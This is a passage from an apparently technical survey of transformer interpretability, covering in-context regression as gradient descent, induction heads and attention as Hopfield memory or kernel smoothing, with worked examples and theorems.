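Proposition 1 only proves that such weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each prompt had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and scalar targets without noise. The task weights came from a standard Gaussian. They trained the layer to minimise the squared error on the query, using 2,048 new tasks at every training step. For comparison, they took one gradient step from zero, with the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

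They compared the layer with gradient descent on 10,000 further tasks, using three measures. The first was the distance between the two predictions. The other two used the derivative of each prediction with respect to $x_q$. Since the layer's output is linear in $x_q$, its derivative is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the examples. They computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the one from gradient descent, which measures whether the two point the same way, and the distance between the two vectors.

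After training, the losses were the same and the fitted vectors were almost perfectly aligned. But neither method had solved the tasks, because even the best single step leaves about half of the variance of $y$ unexplained for data of this kind.

Similar outputs could still come from different algorithms, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Multiplying the query-key product by a constant and dividing the value-projection product by it doesn't change the layer's output, and after they corrected for this freedom, the trained matrices matched the construction. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights also had the same loss. The agreement held outside the training conditions too: when they enlarged the inputs or the task weights, the layer's error rose just as gradient descent's did. The trained layer and gradient descent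 both diverged when applied repeatedly, but after they scaled both updates by 0.75, both improved steadily over 50 repetitions.

The agreement depends on the number of training tasks. Layers trained on a fixed set of very few tasks didn't align with gradient descent, and alignment was nearly perfect only with more than about 2,000 tasks. Some runs also made almost no progress for a long time before the loss dropped suddenly. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

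### Several layers and GD++

With more layers, the trained models no longer matched plain gradient descent because they outperformed it. A two-layer model that applied the same weights twice reached a lower loss than two steps of gradient descent.

To describe what it did, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++. Along with each gradient step, it transforms every input by

$$x_j \leftarrow \Big(I - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top\Big)\,x_j,$$

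where $\gamma$ is one additional number. The same attention head can do both if the upper left block of $W_V$ is the identity and the corresponding block of $P$ is $-\gamma I$.

This helps because the steepest direction of the loss limits the learning rate, so gradient descent makes slow progress in directions that are much flatter. The steepness in each direction is an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and GD++ changes it to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 1 and 6 become 0.81 and 0.96, so a single learning rate works well for both. Training gave almost the same value of $\gamma$, 0.099, for prompts with 25 examples.

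The two-layer model agreed with GD++ in its loss, its fitted weight vectors and its behaviour on rescaled data. A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer also matched GD++ almost perfectly, once each step of GD++ had its own learning rate and $\gamma$, which required fitting ten numbers. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, at least with the simple rescaling that had worked for one layer. The match also worsened for deep models far from the training range. For models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to clip token values to $[-10, 10]$ to keep training stable, and they did the same for gradient descent.

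This is weaker evidence than the one-layer result, because plain gradient descent did not describe the trained models, and the method that replaced it had extra parameters fitted to those models.

Two papers on regression with a single input variable suggest that a model can be as accurate as several steps of gradient descent without performing them, which makes it hard to count steps from outputs alone. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention model from the closed-form solution and finds that its output is approximately that of two gradient steps. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gradient descent needed four steps to perform comparably to a small model that seemed too simple to carry out four steps under the known construction.

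### When MLP blocks, softmax and layer norm return

Gradient descent on a linear model can't fit a curve. But if an MLP block $m$ first transforms the inputs, the same attention weights perform a gradient step on $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\lVert W m(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2$, the loss for linear regression on the transformed inputs. This is Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues, and it requires the MLP to leave the targets $y_i$ unchanged.

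They tested the idea on sine waves of random amplitude and phase, with ten points per prompt. One network embedded each point in 40 dimensions and passed it through an MLP with 160 hidden units and then one linear attention layer. A second network had its attention layer fixed to the gradient-descent construction, and only the rest was trained. Both networks learned nearly the same function before the attention layer and made nearly the same predictions after it. However, both started from the same random weights, which favours similar solutions. The MLP also processed the targets along with the inputs, so the experiment doesn't exactly match the proposition. In another test, a 12-layer model with MLP blocks, four linear attention heads per layer and no layer norm closely resembled 12 steps of GD++ on linear regression.

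With the softmax, a single one-head layer couldn't match the loss of one gradient step, and it aligned considerably less closely with gradient descent. Adding a second head greatly reduced the gap but didn't close it.

Von Oswald and colleagues explain the improvement with the first two terms of the exponential's power series, $e^s \approx 1 + s$ for small scores $s$. The constant term adds a plain average of the values, which the gradient step doesn't contain. With two heads of opposite sign, the constants cancel:

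$$(1 + s_1) - (1 + s_2) = s_1 - s_2.$$

In the trained two-head layer, the two query-key matrices had unwanted entries of opposite sign, and their sum was close to the diagonal matrix used in the construction. The softmax layer thus approximates a gradient step, but only when the scores are small enough for the exponential to be nearly linear.

Layer norm had a similar effect. With normalisation before a single linear layer or between two linear layers, the models had a higher loss than gradient descent and aligned with it less well. Adding more heads didn't help much. The models did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training, presumably because normalisation limits the overshoot.

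The last experiment separated $x$ and $y$ into alternating tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one attention layer, with or without the softmax, can copy each target into the token of its input if the tokens also contain position information. A trained two-layer model reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as copying requires. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train this model with linear attention alone and had to put a softmax in the first layer. The softmax therefore breaks the exact equivalence in the layer that takes the gradient step, but it seems to help an earlier layer prepare the tokens.

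### What the best weights provably are

For a single linear layer, theory explains why training ends at a gradient step. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, consider inputs and task weights from a standard Gaussian, with noise in the targets. They prove that every global minimum of the training loss makes the layer output

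$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, x_i^\top x_q,$$

which is one gradient step from zero. (Here $\eta$ includes the factor $1/N$.) Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed around the same time that training by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches such a minimum.

The proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's fitted weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, is the best possible method for these data. Its solution requires inverting a matrix that depends on the inputs. A single linear attention layer can only multiply and add, so it can't compute that inverse, and one gradient step is the closest it can get on average.

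*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the optimal rate when the data has no noise. In the convention of the worked example, it is $\eta = N/(N+d+1)$ for inputs with $d$ entries. With $N = 2$ and $d = 1$ this is 0.5, so on the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ the optimal layer reaches a weight of 2.5 and predicts 7.5. A rate of 0.4 would give exactly the right prediction for that prompt, but the layer has to use one rate for all prompts.

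If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, in which a matrix replaces the single learning rate. For a direction with variance $\lambda_i$, Ahn and colleagues find the optimal rate

$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac1N\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With ten examples and variances of 4 and 1, the rates are 0.20 and 0.63. As the number of examples grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples.

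"Preconditioned gradient descent" is a broad description, because any query-key matrix gives some preconditioned step as long as the layer uses only the targets as values and only the inputs as keys and queries. The theorem is informative because it shows that the optimal weights have this form and gives the entries of the matrix.

It is also unclear how much we can conclude about learning from this result. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, such as the outputs of random neural networks of any depth. The best layer still took one step of gradient descent on a *linear* regression loss. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the targets. A layer that can express little besides a gradient step will learn one for many kinds of data, but that gives no reason to expect the same from a model that can express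 more.

The theorems are weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues find the global minimum for two layers only when they force most of the weights to be zero and the rest to be symmetric. For any number of layers, they show that the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero within the family of weights that perform preconditioned descent. If the layers may also transform the inputs, the corresponding family performs GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. This result supports GD++ without fitting it to trained models. However, a point where the gradient is zero may not be the global minimum, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several such points. In their experiments, three-layer linear models with five-dimensional inputs did converge to the predicted weights, with a loss near zero.

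They also prove a result for attention that replaces negative scores with zero. If the last row of the query-key matrix is zero and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best weights have the same form as before, with a different constant. But the layer no longer computes a gradient step. In the worked example with the query $-3$, both scores are negative, so the layer outputs 0, whereas gradient descent predicts $-6$.

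### Task weights with a non-zero mean

All the results so far assume that the task weights average to zero. If they cluster around some other vector $w^*$, gradient descent should start from $w^*$, and the usual prompt no longer meets the fourth condition. The value matrix can contain $W_0 = w^*$ and compute the right errors, but the query token holds a zero instead of the starting prediction. In the worked example with a start of 1, the attention sum contributes 3 to the prediction, and the query token should contribute the other 3. Because it holds a zero, the layer outputs 3 instead of 6.

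The layer can partly make up for this by using the example inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ is roughly the identity matrix, so multiplying it by $w^*$ gives roughly $w^*$. But that average varies from prompt to prompt, and the resulting error grows with the size of $w^*$.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. For inputs with independent entries of variance one, the best linear attention layer has a squared error at least

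$$\frac{2}{3(N+1)}\,\lVert w^*\rVert^2$$

higher than the best layer followed by a linear MLP. One of their settings has 20-dimensional inputs, 40 examples, and task weights with mean 10 and variance 1 in each coordinate. There the bound is about 32.5. A predictor that ignored the examples and always used the mean weights would have an error of only 20.

The linear MLP, which is two matrices multiplied with no nonlinearity between them, solves this problem because it can take $x_q$ from the query token and add the missing starting prediction. Zhang and colleagues show that the best such block in effect performs one gradient step from a learned starting point, with a matrix as its learning rate. Leaving out the MLP is therefore harmless in the zero-mean case but harmful here. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) also gives a multi-layer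 construction for preconditioned descent from any starting weights.

Xie, Yuan and colleagues (*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, 2025) tried adding attention heads instead. With ten-dimensional inputs ($d=10$) and ten examples, the loss fell until the layer had 11 heads, then levelled off above the loss of one gradient step from $w^*$. They prove that heads beyond $d+1$ can't lower the best achievable loss. The gap between the two losses grew roughly in proportion to $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ and disappeared when $w^*$ was zero.

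Their correction, yq-LSA, puts a trainable guess $w^\top x_q$ in the query token where the zero was. In their sign convention, a single head with $w = w^*$ then outputs

$$w^{*\top}x_q - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w^{*\top}x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_q,$$

which is exactly the prediction after one gradient step from $w^*$. In training, yq-LSA reached the loss of that step, and its predictions and fitted weight vectors aligned closely with it. Xie and colleagues prove that these weights are a stationary point of the loss as the number of examples goes to infinity, and conjecture that they are the global optimum.

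Another of their theorems is too strong. It states that ordinary linear attention with a non-zero mean has no non-trivial stationary point in the limit of infinitely many examples. But in that limit the average of $y_i x_i$ equals the task's weight vector, so a single step from zero with a learning rate of 1 predicts every answer correctly. The loss is then zero, which is a minimum and therefore a stationary point. Zhang and colleagues' analysis agrees with this, since for a fixed $w^*$ the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The failure does occur for prompts of finite length, but it gets smaller as the prompt gets longer.

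## What does a transformer without MLP blocks compute?

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) keeps the softmax, which the linear-attention equations drop, and removes the MLP blocks instead. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to recover a model's algorithm from its weights. They found that a model with no layers amounts to a table of which word tends to follow which, a tool long used in language modelling. They described a model with one attention layer as that table plus others that also take an earlier word into account.

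### From a bigram table to a sum of paths

A language model first replaces each token with a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. At the end, it multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities. With no layers in between, the logits after token $a$ are column $a$ of $W_U W_E$.

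Such a model uses only the current token, so the best it can do is give each possible next token its bigram probability, which is how often that token follows the current one. Training therefore pushes $W_UW_E$ towards a table of bigram log-probabilities, up to a constant for each current token, which the softmax cancels. If "two" follows "or" three times as often as "one" does, their logits after "or" should differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The fit is usually imperfect because the rank of $W_UW_E$ can't exceed the dimension of the residual vectors, which was typically 768 in the models of Elhage and colleagues, while their vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens.

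Now add one attention layer. Let $e_s$ be the vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $s$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $W_O^h$ be the part of $W_O$ that belongs to head $h$. The residual stream at position $t$ is the embedding plus the heads' outputs, and multiplying it by $W_U$ gives the logits

$$\ell_t = W_UW_E\,e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s\le t}\alpha^h_{ts}\,\big(W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\big)\,e_s.$$

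Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the attention layer and is the bigram table again. Each head adds a term of its own, and two matrices describe what it does:

$$M^h_{OV} = W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E, \qquad M^h_{QK} = W_E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_E.$$

The matrices $M_{QK}$ and $M_{OV}$, called the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits, each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry of $M_{QK}$ for tokens $b$ and $a$ is the score that an earlier token $a$ receives when $b$ is the current token. The formula again omits the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The entry of $M_{OV}$ for tokens $c$ and $a$ is the amount by which full attention to $a$ raises the logit of $c$.

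Together they link three tokens in a skip-trigram, "A … B, then C", where any number of tokens can come between A and B. In one trained model, for instance, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset". Elhage and colleagues conclude that a one-layer attention-only model is "an ensemble of a bigram model and several 'skip-trigram' models".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that most heads in its one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower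 some tokens' own logits.

### A head with a four-word vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary is "one", "two", "by" and "or", and a head should learn the phrases "one by one" and "one or two". Let the QK circuit give an earlier "one" a score of $\ln 9$ when the current word is "by" or "or", and let all other scores be zero. In the prompt "one by", the head then puts 9/10 of its attention on "one" and 1/10 on "by". Let the OV circuit add 3 to the logits of "one" and "two" when the head attends to "one", and nothing when it attends to any other word. The head's contributions to the logits are

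| Prompt | Next word "one" | Next word "two" |
|---|---|---|
| one by | 2.7 (correct) | 2.7 (wrong) |
| one or | 2.7 (wrong) | 2.7 (correct) |

If the direct path is zero everywhere, the probability of "one" after "one by" rises from 25% to 47%, but so does the probability of "two".

Changing the numbers doesn't help, because each entry is the attention from "by" or "or" to "one", multiplied by the effect of "one" on the next word. The table therefore has rank one, so the product of its two correct entries equals the product of its two wrong ones. If both correct entries are 2.7, at least one wrong entry must be 2.7 or more.

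Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in trained heads and call them skip-trigram "bugs". In their example, a single head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They think accepting these errors is probably still a good trade for the model. In the four-word example, a second head would solve the problem, because one head could handle "by" and the other "or". The direct path could also favour "one" after "by", but it would then favour "one" after "two by", where "two" is the better guess.

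### What is exact and what is not

The path expansion is an exact identity for a one-layer model without MLP blocks or normalisation, provided the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ are the ones the softmax produces. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one to record the attention patterns and a second with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The recorded patterns are specific to the prompt, so a new prompt requires recording them again.

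The QK circuit is a table of scores, but the attention a token receives also depends on all the other tokens. In the prompt "one two by", the head in the example gives "one" a weight of 9/11 and adds 2.45 to the two logits. Suppose "or" scores $\ln 81$ when the current word is "by". In "one or by", the weight on "one" falls to 9/91 and the contribution to 0.30, although attending to "or" adds nothing to any logit. If the first word is "two" instead of "one", replacing the middle word with "or" doesn't change the logits. A sum of separate skip-trigram terms would have to change by the same amount in both cases, so it can't describe this head. Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, but their statement that one "can simply read off" skip-trigrams from the matrices understates this dependence.

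*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) tests how much one layer can do. Each prompt contains two different names and then repeats one of them, and the model must output the name that occurs only once. Six names give 60 possible prompts, and the models saw all of them in training. A one-head model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, while a two-head model solved the task perfectly. Adhikari regards the task as beyond bigram and skip-gram models.

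That is true if the tables ignore position. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds $d$ to its own logit and $c$ to every other name's. The single name gets $d+2c$, the repeated name $2d+c$ and an absent name $3c$. The single name's logit is higher than the repeated name's only if $c>d$, and higher than an absent name's only if $d>c$, so it can't be the highest. Averaging over all relabellings of the names extends the argument to tables that treat names differently. But every prompt has the same layout, so a table for each position is enough. Adding 1 for each of the first two names and subtracting 2 for the third gives the single name 1, the repeated name −1 and the others 0. A copying head and a head that suppresses what it attends to could do this.

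The trained heads followed roughly this split, with one contributing mostly to the sum of the two names' directions and the other mostly to their difference. Adhikari also describes the second head as attending to whichever of the first two names isn't repeated. This can be true only on average, because in a single layer the ratio of a head's attention on the first name to its attention on the second can't depend on the third name.

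Biases and positions are easier to handle than the softmax. A bias becomes an ordinary weight once the residual stream has an entry that always equals one. Elhage and colleagues added position information only to the inputs for queries and keys, so it affects attention but not the OV circuit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) expands a one-head model that has position vectors in the residual stream. The expansion is still exact, but positions appear in the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path.

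Layer norm is harder to absorb. Elhage and colleagues included it in their trained models but left it out of their equations. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and offset are fixed operations that fold into the neighbouring weights, but dividing by the vector's size generally can't be folded in because the size changes with the input. Before the first attention layer, however, the input depends only on the token, so one can normalise every column of $W_E$ in advance. A layer norm before the unembedding multiplies the direct path and all the head terms at a position by the same number, which varies with the context. In deeper models, different paths pass through different norms, so their sizes are hard to compare.

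Even where the expansion is exact, its tables differ from ordinary n-gram tables because their entries are contributions to logits rather than counts. The direct path and every head add to the same logits, so an entry can be zero because another head already makes the needed contribution. QK scores can't be compared across current tokens, since adding a constant to all the scores for one query leaves its attention unchanged. Each expanded OV matrix also has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" but too much to hold in one's head.

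### How a second layer produces induction heads

Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that contains the first layer's outputs. Expanding the logits as before gives a path for every choice of at most one head per layer. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 169 paths, of which one is direct, 24 go through a single head and 144 go through a pair. A pair acts as a "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's values. In their two-layer model, the virtual heads had little effect on the loss.

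The larger change is in the attention scores. A second-layer key at position $s$ contains information from the tokens the first layer attended to from $s$ (K-composition), and so does the query at $s$ (Q-composition). The score between two positions now depends on the text around them, so a fixed table with one entry per pair of tokens cannot represent it.

K-composition makes the induction head possible. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token. At each position $s$ it writes a trace of the token at $s-1$ into the residual stream, and a second-layer head can use that trace in its key. Its score then contains the term

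$$e_t^\top M\, e_{s-1},$$

where $M$ is the product of all the matrices along this route. If $M$ has large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, the score is high wherever the token *before* position $s$ is the same as the current token. The head attends to the token at $s$, and a copying OV circuit raises that token's logit. If the text contains "A B" and A occurs again, the model therefore predicts B.

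In the prompt "two or one by two", the previous-token head marks "or" as coming after "two". The last word is also "two", so the second head's query there matches this mark. If the match scores 6 and the other four positions score 0, the second head puts 99% of its attention on "or" and predicts it as the next word. A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because its key for "or" contains that word and perhaps its position, but not the word before it.

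The rule doesn't depend on which words these are. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The copying heads of a one-layer model rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow each other, which random sequences don't follow. As a second check, they computed the eigenvalues of the matching and copying matrices, which were strongly positive for all the induction heads. They had selected these heads by the size of their K-composition, which doesn't by itself imply positive eigenvalues.

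A programming error affected the original diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained just as strong.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer model must grow with the length of the text to do induction reliably. The proof uses the model as a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but only he knows which. Together they write a sequence of $k$ pairs of tokens, where the second token in each pair is one of Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and another at the end of the sequence, so a model that does induction correctly outputs that bit.

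In a softmax head, the sums over Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens are separate until the final division. For each head, Alice therefore only has to send Bob the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. This message has a fixed size for a given model, but Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she must send at least $k$ bits. The product of the number of heads, the vector length and the numerical precision must then grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and vector length, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text length.

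The theorem allows the queries, keys, values and final output to be any functions of their inputs. MLP blocks before or after the attention layer therefore can't replace the second layer, and this result, unlike the path expansion, doesn't require removing them. However, the theorem is about the task, which a two-layer model could solve in another way. For example, if the residual stream contains position information, one head can find the earlier A and copy its position, and a later head can attend to the next position.

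### Why MLP blocks stop the expansion

In a one-layer model with an MLP block, path expansion still works up to the input of each neuron in the block. Without layer norm and biases, that input is

$$W_1W_E\,e_t + \sum_h\sum_{s\le t}\alpha^h_{ts}\,W_1W_O^hW_V^hW_E\,e_s,$$

which gives the amount that each token adds, directly or through a head. From the neurons' outputs to the logits, the map $W_UW_2$ is linear again. But between the two, GELU acts on the whole sum, and GELU of a sum isn't the sum of the GELUs. If one path contributes 2 to a neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{GELU}(-1) = -0.16$. Treating the paths separately would give $1.95 - 0.00 = 1.95$. The effect of a path thus depends on all the other paths into the same neuron, and no table for that path alone can give it. In deeper models, later heads and MLP blocks read these outputs and the problem compounds.

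Some tasks need that nonlinearity. An attention-only model can count which tokens have followed the current context in the prompt and output their frequencies. But the final softmax outputs these frequencies as probabilities if its inputs are their logarithms, so *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) adds an MLP block to compute the logarithms. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the frequencies by 2.2 before the softmax gives the right probabilities, but with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the same factor gives the first token a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.9.

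MLP blocks also change what the direct path represents. Elhage and colleagues expected the direct path in larger models to hold only what the rest of the model doesn't capture, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the bigram table in trained GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They kept the embeddings and set as many other weights as possible to zero while still reproducing bigram predictions. The direct path did not hold the whole table, since the match kept improving as they kept more of the other weights, up to about 10 million. The largest share of these was in the first MLP block.

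The method optimises which weights to keep, and it found bigram predictors even in untrained models, though weaker ones. The selected weights may therefore not be exactly the ones a full model uses for bigram prediction. Still, removing these weights from trained models drastically worsened the models' predictions.

Elhage and colleagues call the attention-only restriction a "very dramatic simplification" and their lack of progress on MLP blocks "a major weakness". They had found individual neurons hard to interpret, apart from some early ones that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. By their count, MLP blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, not counting the embeddings. With residual vectors of length $d$, the four attention matrices have $4d^2$ weights, and the two MLP matrices, with the usual $4d$ neurons, have $8d^2$. They estimated that less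 than the remaining third can be understood without the MLP blocks, because many attention heads interact with them. They still expected the method to explain parts of full transformers, because they had already seen similar induction heads in larger models.

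## Is softmax attention a Hopfield network or a kernel smoother?

An induction head's lookup is a kind of memory recall. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that the attention formula matches the update rule of an associative memory. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) had already written the same formula in *Transformer Dissection* as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging nearby observations. Both identities keep the softmax but leave out other parts of the transformer.

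### An energy function whose update is attention

A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of an energy function. Recall starts from a damaged or incomplete pattern and changes it step by step, never raising the energy, until it reaches a low point. In John Hopfield's 1982 network, every entry is +1 or −1, and the energy depends on the squared dot products between the current state and the patterns. This network can hold about 138 random patterns per 1,000 units. Later versions replaced the square with higher powers and then with an exponential, which raised the capacity to about $2^{d/2}$ patterns of $d$ binary entries each.

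Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to real-valued entries. With the stored patterns $x_1,\dots,x_N$ as the columns of $X$ and the current state $\xi$, the energy is, up to a constant,

$$E(\xi) = \tfrac12\lVert \xi\rVert^2 - \tfrac1\beta \log\sum_{i=1}^N \exp(\beta\, x_i^\top \xi), \qquad \nabla E(\xi) = \xi - X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi).$$

A gradient step of size one cancels $\xi$ and leaves the update

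$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi).$$

This update lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance that the state moves. The second term of $E$, including its minus sign, is concave, so its tangent at the current state lies on or above it. Replacing the term with this tangent gives an upper bound that equals the energy at the current state, and the update moves the state to the minimum of that bound.

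If the state is a query, the patterns are the keys and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_h}$, the softmax in the Hopfield update produces exactly the attention weights of a transformer head. The update averages the keys with these weights, while the head averages the values, so the two outputs are equal if the keys and values are the same vectors.

### What the identity leaves out

Ramsauer and colleagues also allow a matrix after the update, which makes each value a linear function of its key. They note that a transformer replaces the product of the key matrix and this matrix with a separate value matrix. This breaks the identity for most heads. In an induction head, for example, the keys encode the previous token and the values encode the current one, which the keys need not contain.

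*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026), a tutorial chapter on Hopfield networks, limits the equality to one special update, with the stored patterns as both keys and values. With separate values, the head still performs a softmax lookup, but its output is not necessarily a step on the Hopfield energy. A full transformer also has many heads, residual connections, normalisation, MLP blocks, masks and position information. It applies a fixed number of different layers once each, whereas a Hopfield network repeats the same update until the state settles.

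A Hopfield update replaces the state, while an attention block adds its output to the state, so the residual connection alone requires a different energy. Dropping $\tfrac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2$ from the energy gives a gradient step of the right form, $\xi + X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$. But this energy has no minimum, and repeated steps typically make the state grow without limit. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) avoids the convergence question by treating each attention or MLP block as a single gradient step on an energy.

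*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes self-attention as a more general Hopfield network in the limit where the hidden units respond instantly. Restoring the hidden units' dynamics gives a modified attention layer that shares information about attention scores with other layers.

### What the memory can store

Repeating the update always makes the energy converge to its value at a stationary point, but that point needn't be a stored pattern. If no pattern stands out, the state settles near the average of all of them. If a few similar patterns stand apart from the others, it can settle near their average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. A pattern has its own fixed point nearby only if it is well separated, meaning that its dot product with itself is much larger than its dot product with any other pattern.

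Two perpendicular patterns of length one, for instance, have separate fixed points only if $\beta$ is above 2. Otherwise, the state always ends at their average. A transformer with 64-entry keys has $\beta = 1/8$, so the two patterns would have to be longer than 4 to have separate fixed points.

Patterns of unequal length cause another problem. Suppose the patterns are the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from the earlier two-token example. If the state starts at $(1,0)$, both scores are equal, so the first update moves it to $(1, 0.5)$. With $\beta = 1$, further updates take it to $(1, 0.66)$. A larger $\beta$ moves the end point closer to $(1,1)$, so the network can't store $(1,0)$ at any $\beta$.

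The capacity theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues therefore assumes random patterns of equal norm. The number of patterns it guarantees grows exponentially with the dimension but can still be small. In the paper's two numerical examples, which use $\beta = 1$ and a failure probability of 0.1%, it guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. For 64-dimensional patterns of norm 8 with $\beta = 1/8$, the theorem's condition fails at the same failure probability, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

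The actual capacity can exceed this lower bound. Suppose the query equals one of the keys and the other keys are random, all with 64 entries and length 8. The matching key scores 8, and the others score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Attention then puts about 95% of its weight on the matching key if there are 100 keys, but only about 15% if there are 10,000.

### From BERT heads to repeated updates

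In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues measured how many tokens it takes to reach 90% of the attention weight in each of BERT's attention heads, taking the median over many sequences. Many heads in the first layer needed more than half of the tokens. Heads that needed at most 1/32 of them were common in layers 6 to 8, and most heads in the last layers needed between 1/32 and 1/8.

They interpreted these counts as sizes of metastable states, but the counts describe the weights in a single update, which can differ from the weights at the fixed point that iteration would reach. For example, with the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the query $(0,-10)$ puts nearly all its weight on $(1,0)$ in one update, but there is no fixed point near $(1,0)$.

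Sargolzaei (2026), in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, iterated trained attention to convergence. Retrieval accuracy fell to near chance, though the output after one step still contained useful information about the query. Training the model to work with repeated updates didn't solve the problem under any procedure tested.

This is because the fixed points depend only on the patterns and $\beta$. In the same example, the queries $(0,1)$ and $(0,-10)$ give $(1, 0.73)$ and almost exactly $(1, 0)$ after one update, but both converge to $(1, 0.66)$. A memory should ignore small differences between cues, but a transformer may need them. Sargolzaei also points out that even one update discards any part of the query that is perpendicular to all the patterns, though a transformer's residual connection can preserve it.

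### Attention as kernel regression

Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed kernel regression in 1964. Given inputs $k_i$ with observed values $v_i$, it predicts the value at a new input $q$ as

$$\hat f(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(q,k_i)\,v_i}{\sum_j K(q,k_j)},$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how close two inputs are. Choosing $K(q,k) = \exp(\beta\, q^\top k)$ gives softmax attention. This identity places no restriction on the values, so it covers heads with separate value projections. Tsai and colleagues include masks too, by leaving the hidden tokens out of both sums.

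The identity is also less informative, because any positive weights that sum to one can be written this way. Much of the classical theory is about kernels that depend on distance, such as the Gaussian $\exp(-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/2h^2)$, whose bandwidth $h$ sets how far the averaging reaches. To compare it with attention, expand the squared distance:

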